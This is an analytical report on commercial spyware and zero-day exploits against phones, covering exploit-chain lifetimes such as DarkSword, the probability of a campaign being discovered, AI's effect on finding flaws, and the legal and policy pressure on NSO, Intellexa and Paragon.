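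A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, a far smaller share than in the previous several years. Charrier and colleagues see this as a sign that browser protections work, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding.

Incomplete fixes, however, raise the count. If a maker fixes only part of a problem, an attacker may be able to adapt an old exploit instead of developing a new one, and each variant still counts as a new zero-day. A quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public, according to Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021).

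### Spyware companies and state groups

In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to spyware companies than to state-sponsored espionage groups. Decipher's *Google* (2026) gives the figures as 18 and 15. Google linked another nine to groups that hack for money.

These add up to 42, the number of zero-days Google could attribute, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Some articles mistakenly present 42 as the total Google tracked, which was 90. Nobody has said publicly who used the other 48. The 42 include attributions that Google considers only likely. Without those, the figures are 15 for the companies and 12 for the state groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026).

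Spyware companies lead state groups by three in both versions. If state groups used four more of the 48 unattributed zero-days than the companies did, the order would reverse. Missing attributions don't change the total, but they probably make state groups' share look too small, because the most capable agencies are harder to recognise.

The figures also cover all software. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to state groups were in security products and equipment at the edge of networks, while spyware companies concentrate on phones and browsers. So the companies' lead was probably larger among the phone flaws that Google could attribute.

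Google compares exploits that governments get from these companies with exploits that state-sponsored groups use on their own, so the companies' lead doesn't mean that they spy more than governments do. The state-sponsored category includes many groups that are not top-tier agencies, and Chinese groups account for at least ten of its 15 zero-days.

### The chance that a campaign comes to light

The more people a campaign targets, the more likely somebody is to discover it. Let *n* be the number of targets and *p* the chance that any one of them leads to the discovery, perhaps because Apple notices the attack or a researcher examines the phone. The chance that one target doesn't expose the campaign is 1 − *p*. If the targets are independent of each other, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The campaign therefore comes to light with probability

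1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The following numbers are invented. Each row describes an attacker who runs ten campaigns.

| Targets per campaign (*n*) | Chance of discovery per target (*p*) | Chance that a campaign comes to light | Expected discoveries out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 9.5 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 26% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.05 |

The attackers in the first and last rows are equally active, but investigators can expect to discover about 190 times as many campaigns by the first. Most of the gap comes from the number of targets. Cutting the targets from 300 to 5, with the chance per target still at 1%, reduces the expected discoveries from 9.5 to about 0.5. The lower chance per target in the last row then divides that by roughly ten.

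The simple formula treats targets as independent, so it overstates the chance of discovery whenever they share a reason for staying hidden. If an implant leaves no trace that anyone can recognise, examining 300 phones is no better than examining five. Suppose half of the large campaigns use such an implant, with *p* = 0, and the other half use one with *p* = 2%. The average is still 1%, but only about five of the ten campaigns are discovered instead of 9.5.

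Discovering a campaign doesn't necessarily add a zero-day to the count either. Investigators first have to identify the flaw, which may be impossible if all they have is a process name in a log. The gap between attacks and counted zero-days is therefore wider than one would expect from the formula alone.

### What the counts can support

The counts are useful as lower bounds. In 2025, attackers exploited at least 15 flaws in mobile operating systems before a fix was available. Apple says only that a flaw "may have been exploited", so a few entries could be mistaken, but a company has little reason to report attacks on its own products without evidence.

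Counts can also show trends, preferably within one platform whose maker marks flaws the same way each year. Apple had eight zero-days in 2025. The CoreGraphics flaw it fixed in September 2026 was only its second that year, according to *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The drop is large, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources and the second covers only nine months. iPhones may have become harder to attack, attackers may be relying more on n-days, or investigators may be missing more. The drop doesn't show that attackers targeted fewer people, since Apple sent two large waves of spyware warnings in 2026.

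The counts can't show how many zero-days attackers have today. Every flaw in Google's data for 2025 already had a fix, so none was still a zero-day. Estimating how many remain hidden would require knowing how likely investigators are to find a flaw and how long a flaw usually remains a zero-day.

The counts also can't show what share of zero-days belongs to top-tier agencies. Suppose an agency ran a hundred campaigns like those in the last row of the table, each with five targets and a 0.1% chance of discovery per target. The chance that none of the campaigns were discovered would be about 61%, so investigators who had never found one couldn't rule out that the agency had run a hundred.

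## What it means for an exploit chain to be burned, and how long that takes

An exploit is *burned* when an attacker can no longer rely on it because somebody else discovered the flaw and the software's maker fixed it. An exploit chain can be burned for one target but still work on another whose iPhone doesn't have Apple's update.

### Five events behind one word

"Burned" can refer to at least five events, and each can happen without the others.

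| Event | What happens | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Somebody outside the operation finds the exploit or a flaw it needs | A fix, if the finder keeps quiet or the maker needs time |
| Fix | The maker releases an update | Installation by the phones' owners |
| Uptake | Most phones run the fixed version | The update on the target's own phone |
| Public exposure | Investigators or the maker describe the attack | A fix, if the maker is still working on it |
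| Abandonment | The operator stops using the chain | Discovery by anyone else |

FORCEDENTRY was publicly known for almost three weeks while it still worked on fully updated iPhones. Citizen Lab named it and described its traces on 24 August 2021, in a report on hacked Bahraini activists, but hadn't yet recovered the exploit. It sent Apple the files on 7 September. Apple released the fix on 13 September, and Citizen Lab disclosed the flaw the same day, as Fortune (2021) reported.

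Apple fixed the iMessage flaw that Graphite used about four months before disclosing it. The same update fixed another exploited flaw, which Apple announced at the time, and The Hacker News' *Apple Zero-Click Flaw in Messages* (2025) notes that nobody knows why Apple didn't disclose the iMessage flaw then too. Paragon could have noticed that its exploit had stopped working on updated phones, but the public couldn't have known about the attack until Apple disclosed the flaw.

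A maker can also destroy an exploit by accident. If a programmer at Apple fixes an ordinary bug or rewrites an old decoder, an attacker who depended on that code loses an exploit that nobody else knew about. But an intelligence agency that discovers a rival's exploit may keep it for its own use, leaving the flaw unfixed.

People usually install a fix weeks or months after its release because they put off updates. When the software's maker can stop an attack on its own servers, as WhatsApp did with Graphite on Android, users are protected as soon as it deploys the fix.

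Abandonment is the hardest of the five to observe, because when a chain's traces stop appearing on victims' phones, the operator may have stopped using it or may have learned to hide it better.

### Five chains, dated

LANDFALL, listed in the table below, is spyware for Samsung phones. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described it in November 2025. It arrived in malicious image files. Google's reviewers probably examined the same files, but they couldn't confirm an attack before the fix.

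| Chain | First known use | Discovery | Fix | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORCEDENTRY | February 2021 | By August 2021 | 13 September 2021 | Traces on 24 August 2021, the flaw on 13 September |
| BLASTPASS | 23 August 2023 | Around the start of September 2023 | 7 September 2023 | 7 September 2023 |
| Graphite through iMessage | January 2025 | Not disclosed, but before the fix if Apple knew of the attack | 10 February 2025 | 12 June 2025 |
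| LANDFALL | July 2024 (a sample, not a confirmed attack) | September 2024, when Samsung received a report of the flaw | April 2025 | 7 November 2025 |
| DarkSword | Early November 2025 | November 2025 | July 2025 to 11 February 2026, flaw by flaw | 18 March 2026 |

These dates give the following intervals:

| Chain | From first known use to fix | From fix to publication |
|---|---|---|
| FORCEDENTRY | About 7 months | None |
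| BLASTPASS | 15 days | None |
| Graphite through iMessage | 10 to 40 days | About 4 months |
| LANDFALL | About 8½ months | About 7 months |
| DarkSword | About 14 weeks, to the last fix | 35 days, from the last fix |

The intervals from first known use to fix are minimums, because attackers may have used an exploit before the earliest case that investigators have found. For example, after Citizen Lab reported BLASTPASS in September 2023, Amnesty International found that somebody had sent the exploit to the Indian journalist Anand Mangnale on 23 August. That finding moved the first known use back to 15 days before the fix, and an older trace on another phone would move it back further.

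LANDFALL is an exception, because its first date is the day somebody uploaded a malicious image to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware. The upload proves the exploit existed by July 2024, but the uploader could have been a target or an attacker checking whether antivirus programs would recognise the file.

The table also doesn't show how long a typical chain lasts, because it includes only chains that were caught. A chain that an agency had used unnoticed since 2022 would be missing from it. Operation Triangulation, which Kaspersky traced back to 2019 and reported in 2023, suggests that much longer runs happen, but the campaign's operators may have replaced their exploits several times in those four years.

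### DarkSword's six flaws

DarkSword is the best public example of an exploit chain burning gradually. It worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its analysis on 18 March 2026, together with the security companies Lookout and iVerify.

| Where the flaw was | What it gave the attacker | Fixed in | Zero-day, by Google's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safari's JavaScript engine | Entry on versions before iOS 18.6 | iOS 18.6 (July 2025) | No |
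| Safari's JavaScript engine | Entry on iOS 18.6 and 18.7 | iOS 18.7.3 and 26.2 (December 2025) | Yes |
| dyld, which loads program code | A way around a check on tampered memory addresses | iOS 26.3 (February 2026) | Yes |
| ANGLE, a graphics library | Escape from the web page's sandbox | iOS 18.7.3 and 26.2 (December 2025) | Yes |
| Kernel, memory management | Control of a process with wider rights | iOS 18.7.2 and 26.1 (November 2025) | No |
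| Kernel, file system | Control of the kernel | iOS 18.7.2 and 26.1 (November 2025) | No |

The full analysis by Google's team marks three of the six flaws as zero-days. It is a better guide than the summary by a member of that team, *DarkSword* (Larsen, 2026), which calls all six zero-days.

An attack on any one phone used five of the six flaws, because each phone needed only one of the two ways in, and all five had to work. A phone with the November update was therefore safe from the chain as Google recovered it, even though three of the chain's flaws remained open until December or February. An attacker with a different kernel exploit could still have used those three. *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) says that the DarkSword fixes "first shipped in 2025". This is right about the chain but not about every flaw in it, because Apple fixed the dyld flaw in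 iOS 26.3, which came out on 11 February 2026 according to Cyber Security News (2026).

A fix in one product can also help attackers exploit another. Chrome and Safari both use Google's ANGLE. SecurityWeek reported that Google fixed the flaw in Chrome a week before Apple's update. During that week, anyone could compare the old and new versions of Chrome to look for the flaw that iPhones still had.

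### Who used it, and where

Google first saw DarkSword in early November 2025, in Saudi Arabia. The attacker, a group Google labels UNC6748, had set up a website that looked like part of Snapchat. The page loaded the exploit in an invisible frame and then sent the visitor to the real Snapchat. If the visitor was using Chrome, the page tried to reopen itself in Safari, probably because the group had no exploit for Chrome.

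In late November a customer of PARS Defense used the chain in Turkey, and another of its customers used it in Malaysia in January 2026. PARS Defense took more care than UNC6748 by encrypting the exploits on their way to the phone, which makes it harder for investigators to recover them from network records.

By December 2025, UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group, was planting the chain on Ukrainian websites. Apple had fixed both kernel flaws by then. The group's version also didn't support iOS 18.7, which the other users' versions had supported earlier. Its code contained a Russian comment about one setting that roughly translates as "if uid is still needed, just install it". The group evidently hadn't written that part of the code and wasn't sure what it did.

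Google thinks all of these users adapted the same basic code, supplied by DarkSword's unidentified developers. None of them needed the skill to find the flaws themselves, so it is risky to infer an attacker's skill from the quality of its exploits. Shared code also means that one discovery can threaten several operations at once.

### After the fixes

By the time Google published, fixes for all six flaws were available. The following two weeks went like this:

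- **18 March 2026:** Google describes the chain.
- **23 March:** Somebody posts a version of DarkSword on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, as AppleInsider reported.
- **24 March:** Apple releases iOS 18.7.7.
- **26 March:** A Russian group sends out a wave of emails with links to DarkSword.
- **1 April:** Apple offers iOS 18.7.7 to many more phones.

The Russian group was Star Blizzard, also called TA446, which the security company Proofpoint associates with Russia's FSB intelligence service. Its emails imitated invitations from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. SecurityWeek's *Russian APT Star Blizzard Adopts DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit* lists targets in government, universities, finance, law and think tanks. According to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users* (2026), the group was separate from UNC6353 and hadn't targeted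 Apple devices before. It gained the ability to attack iPhones three days after the code appeared online, but by then the chain no longer worked on fully updated phones.

DarkSword still had many potential victims. iVerify estimated that about 200 million devices ran iOS 18.4 to 18.6.2 and might be vulnerable, SecurityWeek (2026) reported. Many of their owners had chosen not to upgrade to iOS 26, and before 1 April many couldn't get all of Apple's latest fixes without upgrading. Apple then let these phones install iOS 18.7.7 automatically. In May, Schneier (2026) wrote in *DarkSword Malware* that people were using the leaked version more broadly.

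The leak was probably the worst of these events for the developers, who presumably made money by supplying only a few customers. Star Blizzard's use of the chain began with the leak. Total use of a chain can rise after it is discovered, patched and exposed, although by then it no longer works against the most careful targets.

Google still had reasons to publish its article. Attackers were already using DarkSword in four countries, and an attack through a web page sends its code to every phone it tries to infect, so others could have captured the code. The article also gave investigators the server addresses and file traces they needed to look for victims. It is not known whether the article hastened the leak.

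### Replacing one link

Before Google saw DarkSword, Apple had already blocked its older Safari exploit with the release of iOS 18.6 in July 2025. DarkSword still worked because its developers had a second Safari exploit that ran on iOS 18.6, which they could combine with the same sandbox escapes and kernel exploits. UNC6748 began using the second exploit several days after Google first noticed the group.

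The new code did not support iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months earlier, so Google infers that the developers wrote the code months before UNC6748 deployed it. Later in November the group received a version with the memory positions for iOS 18.7 added. This update was maintenance, since the flaw was the same and only the phone's software had changed.

The repairs had errors that made the server send exploits to the wrong phones, where they were of little use. One update sent the exploit for iOS 18.6 to phones running older versions too, and a later one sent the exploit for 18.7 to every phone. PARS Defense and UNC6353 had versions that sent each phone the correct exploit.

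How much a fix sets an attacker back therefore depends on which link it breaks and whether the attacker has a replacement. If Apple fixes the only kernel flaw a spyware company knows, every chain that ends with it fails, whether it starts with an image, a link or an ad. If the company has three ways into Safari and Apple fixes one, the company can switch to another, and its customers might not notice. The replacement flaw is sometimes in the same software. In September 2025, five months after fixing the flaw LANDFALL used, Samsung fixed another exploited flaw in the same image library, though nobody has shown that the same attackers used both.

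"Burned" is most precise when applied to a single exploit. A chain is burned only if it contains an exploit that no longer works and its owner can't replace it, or decides not to.

### The Serbian infection and its version number

The Pegasus infection of the Serbian student activist may be an example of a customer using an exploit long after its fix, but the reported dates conflict. Citizen Lab dated the infection to December 2025 and January 2026 but wrote that Apple had "subsequently" patched the exploit "as of iOS 18.4.1". Mascellino (2026), in *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*, and The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) both date that version to April 2025, which would put the fix more than seven months before the attack. Neither article mentions the conflict.

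There are two ways to resolve the conflict:

1. The version number is right, and "subsequently" refers to some earlier point, such as when NSO developed the exploit. The phone was running old software and the exploit was an n-day.
2. The version number is a mistake for a later one. Apple issued the fix after the attack, and NSO had a zero-click exploit that worked on much newer iPhones in the winter of 2025–26.

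A mistake in the infection dates is less likely, because Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab gave the same months in a statement that the SHARE Foundation published.

Citizen Lab's page has no correction notice that would settle the matter, and its last-modified date is 2 September 2026, the day the brief came out. The brief's closing advice is slight evidence for the second reading, because it refers to a patch in "recent iOS versions", an odd description of software that was then 17 months old. In support of the other reading, iOS 18.4.1 did fix two flaws that attackers had already exploited in targeted attacks. One was in the code that processes audio in media files, which a malicious message could plausibly exploit. Citizen Lab hasn't said whether this was the flaw.

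The first reading seems more likely, mainly because a specific version number is harder to get wrong than one adverb, but that reading is too uncertain to rely on heavily. If the version number is wrong, the case is evidence of a recent NSO zero-day and doesn't show that NSO's customers rely on old exploits.

An earlier Serbian case is firmer evidence that attackers will at least try a zero-click exploit on phones that can resist it. Citizen Lab's *Spyware Targeting Against Serbian Civil Society* (2023) found that an attack on two activists in August 2023 came through HomeKit. Their iPhones were up to date and stopped the attack. Apple had changed HomeKit six months earlier. The method resembled several Pegasus exploits, but there were too few traces to confirm which spyware it was.

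### In storage and in use

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), the best-known study of how long zero-days last, measured something different from the intervals above. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private group that found flaws and developed exploits for them.

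Ablon and Bogart calculated that the flaws stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They also estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws in a year.

This is a lifetime *in storage*, which starts when somebody finds a flaw and may be years before anyone attacks with it. A lifetime *in use* starts with the first attack, and every attack after that may leave a trace. An exploit could spend five years in storage and last two weeks in use.

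A little arithmetic shows how storage and use combine. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders disclose a particular flaw within a year, and *k* the number of flaws in the chain. As before, *n* is the number of targets and *p* the chance that any one of them leads to discovery. If all of these are independent, the chance that the chain gets through the year intact is

(1 − *q*)^*k* × (1 − *p*)^*n*

This example uses RAND's 5.7% for *q* and a chain of five flaws, as in a DarkSword attack on a phone. The values of *p* and *n* are invented.

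| Use during the year | Chance that the chain is intact after a year |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 5 targets, *p* = 1% | 71% |
| 300 targets, *p* = 0.1% | 55% |
| 300 targets, *p* = 1% | 4% |

An exploit chain has a one in four chance that at least one of its flaws will become known even if nobody uses it. With five targets, the attacks add only a few percentage points to that risk. With 300 targets and a 1% chance of discovery for each, the attacks account for nearly all of the risk. These figures count a chain as intact only while every flaw in it is secret, so an owner with spare exploits would do better than they suggest.

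RAND's numbers come from a single group, whose stock might not resemble that of NSO or a top-tier agency. The 5.7% covers only flaws that became public, so the study would have missed any that another government had also found but kept secret. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris of Harvard, examined bugs reported to the makers of browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year. That figure may overstate the rate for bugs that exploit developers choose to keep, which are probably harder to find than those researchers report.

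Phones also differ from most of the software in RAND's sample. Apple releases a new version of iOS every year and many smaller updates in between, and any of them can break an exploit without fixing the flaw it relies on. DarkSword's developers had to adjust their code for iOS 18.7, so an iPhone chain stored for 6.9 years would very likely need a lot of work. RAND's study also predates capable AI models, which may have changed the discovery rate more than anything else.

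### What AI changes

AI models can now find serious flaws in widely used software quickly and cheaply. Software makers use these models to find flaws before attackers do, but attackers can also use them to replace burned exploits.

The effect on stored exploits is easier to predict. If more people search the same code with similar models, they will probably find the same flaws more often. Suppose each flaw's yearly chance of disclosure rises from 5.7% to 30%. The chance that an unused five-flaw chain lasts the year intact then falls from 75% to 17%. The 30% is invented, but the example shows how much more a rise in the discovery rate threatens a chain than a single flaw. An owner who expects this rise has less reason to save an exploit for later.

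The cost of replacing a burned chain is harder to predict. Keeping a chain ready costs about as much per year as the cost of building it divided by the number of years it lasts. If AI makes chains ten times cheaper to build but halves their lifetime, the yearly cost falls to a fifth. If AI halves the building cost but cuts their lifetime to a tenth, the yearly cost rises fivefold. Models are good at finding flaws, but that is consistent with either outcome.

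Whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage depends largely on how many usable flaws remain in the code that strangers can reach, such as the decoders behind iMessage. If there are thousands, fixing fifty makes little difference because attackers can easily find another. If there are a few dozen, a phone maker with good AI models and its own source code could remove most of them and keep new ones out by checking each change before release. An attacker also needs several flaws that work together on the target's version of iOS, so fixing any one of them can break the chain.

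Some evidence comes from phone software itself. In November 2025 Apple credited Google's AI system Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, the engine behind Safari. Apple fixed them in iOS 26.1, which also closed DarkSword's two kernel flaws. Cyber Security News counted just over 40 flaws fixed in iOS 26.3 in February 2026, whereas Apple's update of 26 October fixed hundreds. AI is a likely reason for the increase, but two updates aren't a trend, and large releases usually contain more fixes than small ones.

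AI also makes the period after a fix more dangerous. Turning a fix into a working exploit used to take skilled people days or weeks, and Google's researchers suspect that attackers now use AI to do it. Releasing fixes faster therefore protects people who update immediately but exposes those who wait, particularly on Android.

It is unclear how many of attackers' exploits the recent fixes have broken. Apple marked none of the flaws fixed in its large October update as exploited. Some could still have been part of an undiscovered exploit chain, in which case only the chain's owner would know that the update had broken it.

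## What exposure costs spyware companies and their customers

A spyware company that loses an exploit can build or buy another. It loses its business only if customers leave, investors stop funding it or governments cut it off. In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million, and Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025) called the damages a "critical deterrent". That is true only if exposure costs a company more than it earns from the attacks that risk exposure. Exposure deters government customers only if it harms them too.

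### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

In May 2019 WhatsApp discovered that attackers were using a flaw in its voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO that October. NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code to build its own version of the app, which it called the WhatsApp Installation Server. This program sent messages with hidden malicious code through WhatsApp's servers.

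WhatsApp and Meta's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025) quotes what NSO told the court in 2020. The alleged attacks had lasted about 40 days, and since 13 May 2019 there had been "Nothing". Evidence that NSO later had to provide showed that it had attacked WhatsApp both before and after those 40 days. It had used three methods in turn:

- **Heaven** worked until WhatsApp changed its servers in September and December 2018.
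- **Eden** was ready by February 2019. NSO's customers used it on the 1,400 devices, and WhatsApp blocked it in May.
- **Erised** came next. NSO went on using it after WhatsApp had sued, until further changes to WhatsApp stopped it some time after May 2020.

NSO needed only about two months to replace Heaven. Tamir Gazneli, NSO's head of research and development, answered "this is our business" when a lawyer asked him in September 2024 whether the company still put effort into getting around WhatsApp's security.

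Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable in December 2024 for breaking federal and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. She also penalised NSO for not handing over Pegasus's source code, according to *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp* by Davis Polk, which represented WhatsApp. Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* argues that the ruling is a limited precedent because it relies on such penalties and leaves important legal questions open. A spyware company that obeyed the court's orders could still contest those questions.

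The jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensatory damages and $167,254,000 in punitive damages against NSO. In October 2025 Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensatory damages, which reduced the total award by about 97%. She explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) that a higher ratio would require "particularly egregious" conduct, and that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era for her to conclude that NSO's conduct met that standard. The remaining money goes to WhatsApp and Meta, and the people whose phones were attacked receive none of it.

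### What NSO charged and spent

The trial also revealed some of NSO's prices. The Times of Israel's *Israel’s NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million* reports that between 2018 and 2020 European governments paid a standard price of $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time. CTech, an Israeli business news site, describes an NSO research team of 140 people with a $50 million budget, part of which was for finding and exploiting flaws in phones. The last column of the table divides each amount by the price of a standard licence.

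| Item | Amount | Standard licences |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for 15 devices at a time | $7 million | 1 |
| Option to hack phones outside the customer's country | $1–2 million | 0.1–0.3 |
| Total payments from the CIA and FBI | $7.6 million | 1.1 |
| Research team's budget | $50 million | 7 |
| Damages awarded by the jury | $167.7 million | 24 |
| Damages after the reduction | $4.4 million | 0.6 |

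The jury's award might have bankrupted NSO. The reduced award is less than the price of a single European licence, and NSO may well have spent more on six years of lawyers' fees. Replacing exploits was also a routine expense for NSO. Seven or eight standard licences would have paid for the whole research team, including the people who built Eden after WhatsApp blocked Heaven.

### The ban on using WhatsApp

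WhatsApp and Meta had also asked for an injunction, a court order that forbids future conduct, arguing that damages alone might be little more than a "speeding ticket". Hamilton agreed, and the formal order followed in November 2025. The order bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts or building technology that interacts with WhatsApp, and requires the company to destroy the code it already has.

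NSO told Judge Hamilton that such an order could "force NSO out of business". It appealed, and MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction* (2025) reports that Hamilton refused to suspend the ban during the appeal. In Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed that May, eleven civil society groups asked the appeals court to uphold the ban.

NSO's prediction hasn't come true so far. The ban covers only WhatsApp, and in the first months after the judge granted it, Pegasus infected the Serbian student's phone through iMessage.

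In June 2026 WhatsApp went back to court and accused NSO of breaking the order. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) describes the alleged attacks as similar to earlier one-click campaigns. WhatsApp also attributed 23 new accounts to NSO, but its only evidence for this was a statement by one Meta investigator, who didn't disclose how he had linked them to the company.

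On 16 October, Hamilton rejected WhatsApp's request to hold NSO in contempt. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, stresses that the judge found only that WhatsApp hadn't proved NSO disobeyed the order, not that NSO had obeyed it. WhatsApp had withheld detail about its methods because it feared helping spyware companies avoid detection. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, quotes the judge as saying that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by doing so. Apple had dropped its lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 over a similar fear.

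Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. That overstates the problem, because WhatsApp won the original case largely with evidence from NSO's own files and staff, though winning took more than five years. A company that wants a court to stop new attacks within months has to rely on what it has detected itself, which is the evidence it least wants to share.

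### Trade restrictions, sanctions and the Greek trial

The US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List in November 2021 because foreign governments had used their spyware against officials, journalists, businesspeople and embassy workers. American companies need a licence to export technology to anyone on the list. NSO has lobbied to be removed, and the Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the US government had refused.

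The Treasury went further with Intellexa, the maker of Predator, imposing sanctions that freeze the targets' assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. In March 2024 it sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian; Sara Hamou, who managed its network of companies; and five of those companies. It added five more people and another company in September.

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Hamou and two of the others, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Less than two months later, a Greek court convicted Hamou, Dilian and two other businessmen over the use of Predator in Greece. Citizen Lab reports that Hamou was sentenced to eight years in prison, pending appeal.

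A prison sentence could deter people whom a fine wouldn't, because a company can't pass prison time on to its customers. The Greek sentence matters only if it survives the appeal, and it matters most to executives who live in Greece or want to travel in Europe. The case also depended on a national scandal and on victims who pursued it for years. There are few other criminal convictions of spyware executives to compare it with.

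### New owners and old colleagues

American investors bought control of NSO in October 2025, the same month Hamilton reduced the damages. The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it, so it didn't prevent Americans from buying NSO. The new owners reportedly invested tens of millions of dollars. A 2019 buyout had valued NSO at about $1 billion, though NSO's debts may explain part of the difference.

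Before the damages trial, a lawyer told The Record that a large award could lead private equity firms to avoid spyware companies at odds with US national security and favour others. In line with this, Paragon's private equity owner has kept the company since buying it in December 2024, a month before WhatsApp revealed the Graphite attacks. But the prediction fits NSO poorly, because Americans bought it while it was on a US blacklist.

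Candiru had changed its registered name four times by 2020, before the Commerce Department blacklisted it. People also move between companies. Eric Banoun, who sat on the board of Discover-Tech from 2020 to 2025, had co-founded two surveillance firms with close ties to NSO and Intellexa, according to Citizen Lab. Officials have to update a blacklist of companies as such changes happen, and listing individuals can miss whoever replaces them.

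### Whether the pressure works

NSO's decline after 2021 is the best evidence that pressure works. The company cut about 100 jobs in August 2022, its chief executive stepped down, and its value fell sharply. It also failed to sell Pegasus to police in Los Angeles, San Diego, San Francisco and Idaho, although CTech doesn't say in its account of the trial whether NSO's reputation was the reason.

President Joe Biden's order of March 2023 has probably mattered more than the court's damages. It prohibited federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses risks to national security or that foreign governments have misused. This gave companies a reason to avoid scandal, because the United States is potentially their most valuable customer. But the effect depends on who enforces the order. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The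 government soon suspended the contract for a review, but allowed it to resume in August 2025, seven months after the Graphite attacks became public.

However, the attacks have continued. Candiru's spyware infected devices at Al Jazeera in 2024 or 2025, more than two years after the blacklisting. Google reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still using new zero-days despite the sanctions. Pegasus infected the phone of the University of Belgrade's rector in 2026. Apple's waves of warnings also reach at least as many countries as they did in 2024.

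Exposure may still have deterred some spyware activity. Nobody can count the investors who stayed away, the engineers who took other jobs or the sales a company refused because it feared a scandal. Without the pressure, there might have been many more attacks. But there is little evidence that exposure puts spyware companies out of business. NSO, the most exposed of them, has survived a blacklist, a trial and a ban from the world's most popular messaging app.

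Exposure seems to weaken one company but leave its customers free to go to another. A government that wants to read a journalist's messages doesn't care much whether it uses Pegasus, Predator or Graphite. A competitor may even gain from a scandal if it can present itself as more responsible, as Paragon did until its own customers were caught.

### What customers have paid

A customer whose operation is exposed loses access to the target and perhaps its licence. Losing the exploit does more damage to the company, which has to replace it, and to other customers who were using it. Most of the harm from a customer's carelessness therefore falls on others, unless the company threatens to cut that customer off.

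Some officials have lost their jobs. Spain dismissed the head of its intelligence service in May 2022, after the Catalan affair and the discovery of Pegasus on the prime minister's phone. That August, the head of Greek intelligence and a senior aide to the Greek prime minister resigned. Polish prosecutors accuse a former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, of crimes that include misusing a fund for crime victims to pay for Pegasus. He denies the accusations. These cases came from domestic politics, and the Polish case followed a change of government.

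Most governments have faced much milder consequences. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes European victims who spend years in court and get few answers because governments invoke national security. Those convicted in Greece were businesspeople, and a senior prosecutor had cleared the country's intelligence service in 2024. When a Spanish judge tried to investigate the attacks on Spain's own ministers, Israel didn't cooperate, and El País reported in January 2026 that this had blocked the inquiry.

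WhatsApp's case didn't penalize or restrict NSO's customers either. techpartner.news' *Meta and NSO court clash ends in US$168 million defeat* reports that NSO's lawyers confirmed in court that Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Uzbekistan were among them. But WhatsApp hadn't sued these governments, and Hamilton excluded foreign governments from the injunction, so it bars only NSO, and not a government, from using WhatsApp to install Pegasus.

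Investigators can rarely name who operated the spyware, so the companies that make it face most of the public shame and lawsuits, even when a government decided to attack a particular journalist.

Clingendael's *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side* concludes that governments should begin with their own purchases. This is sensible, since a company can't survive without buyers, but many of the buyers are governments that would have to agree on the limits. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told Smalley that European countries had signalled support for the technology by becoming customers.

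### The Pall Mall guidelines

The main attempt to get governments to agree is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in London in 2024. It produced a code of practice for states in 2025, which 27 countries have signed. On 11 November 2026, at a conference in Paris, it added guidelines for companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools.

Under the guidelines, these companies should vet customers, monitor how customers use the tools, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. They should also "consider" remedies for victims. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 43 countries attended and 14 endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. Companies face no penalties for ignoring them. The governments that buy the tools and license their export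 are supposed to press companies to comply.

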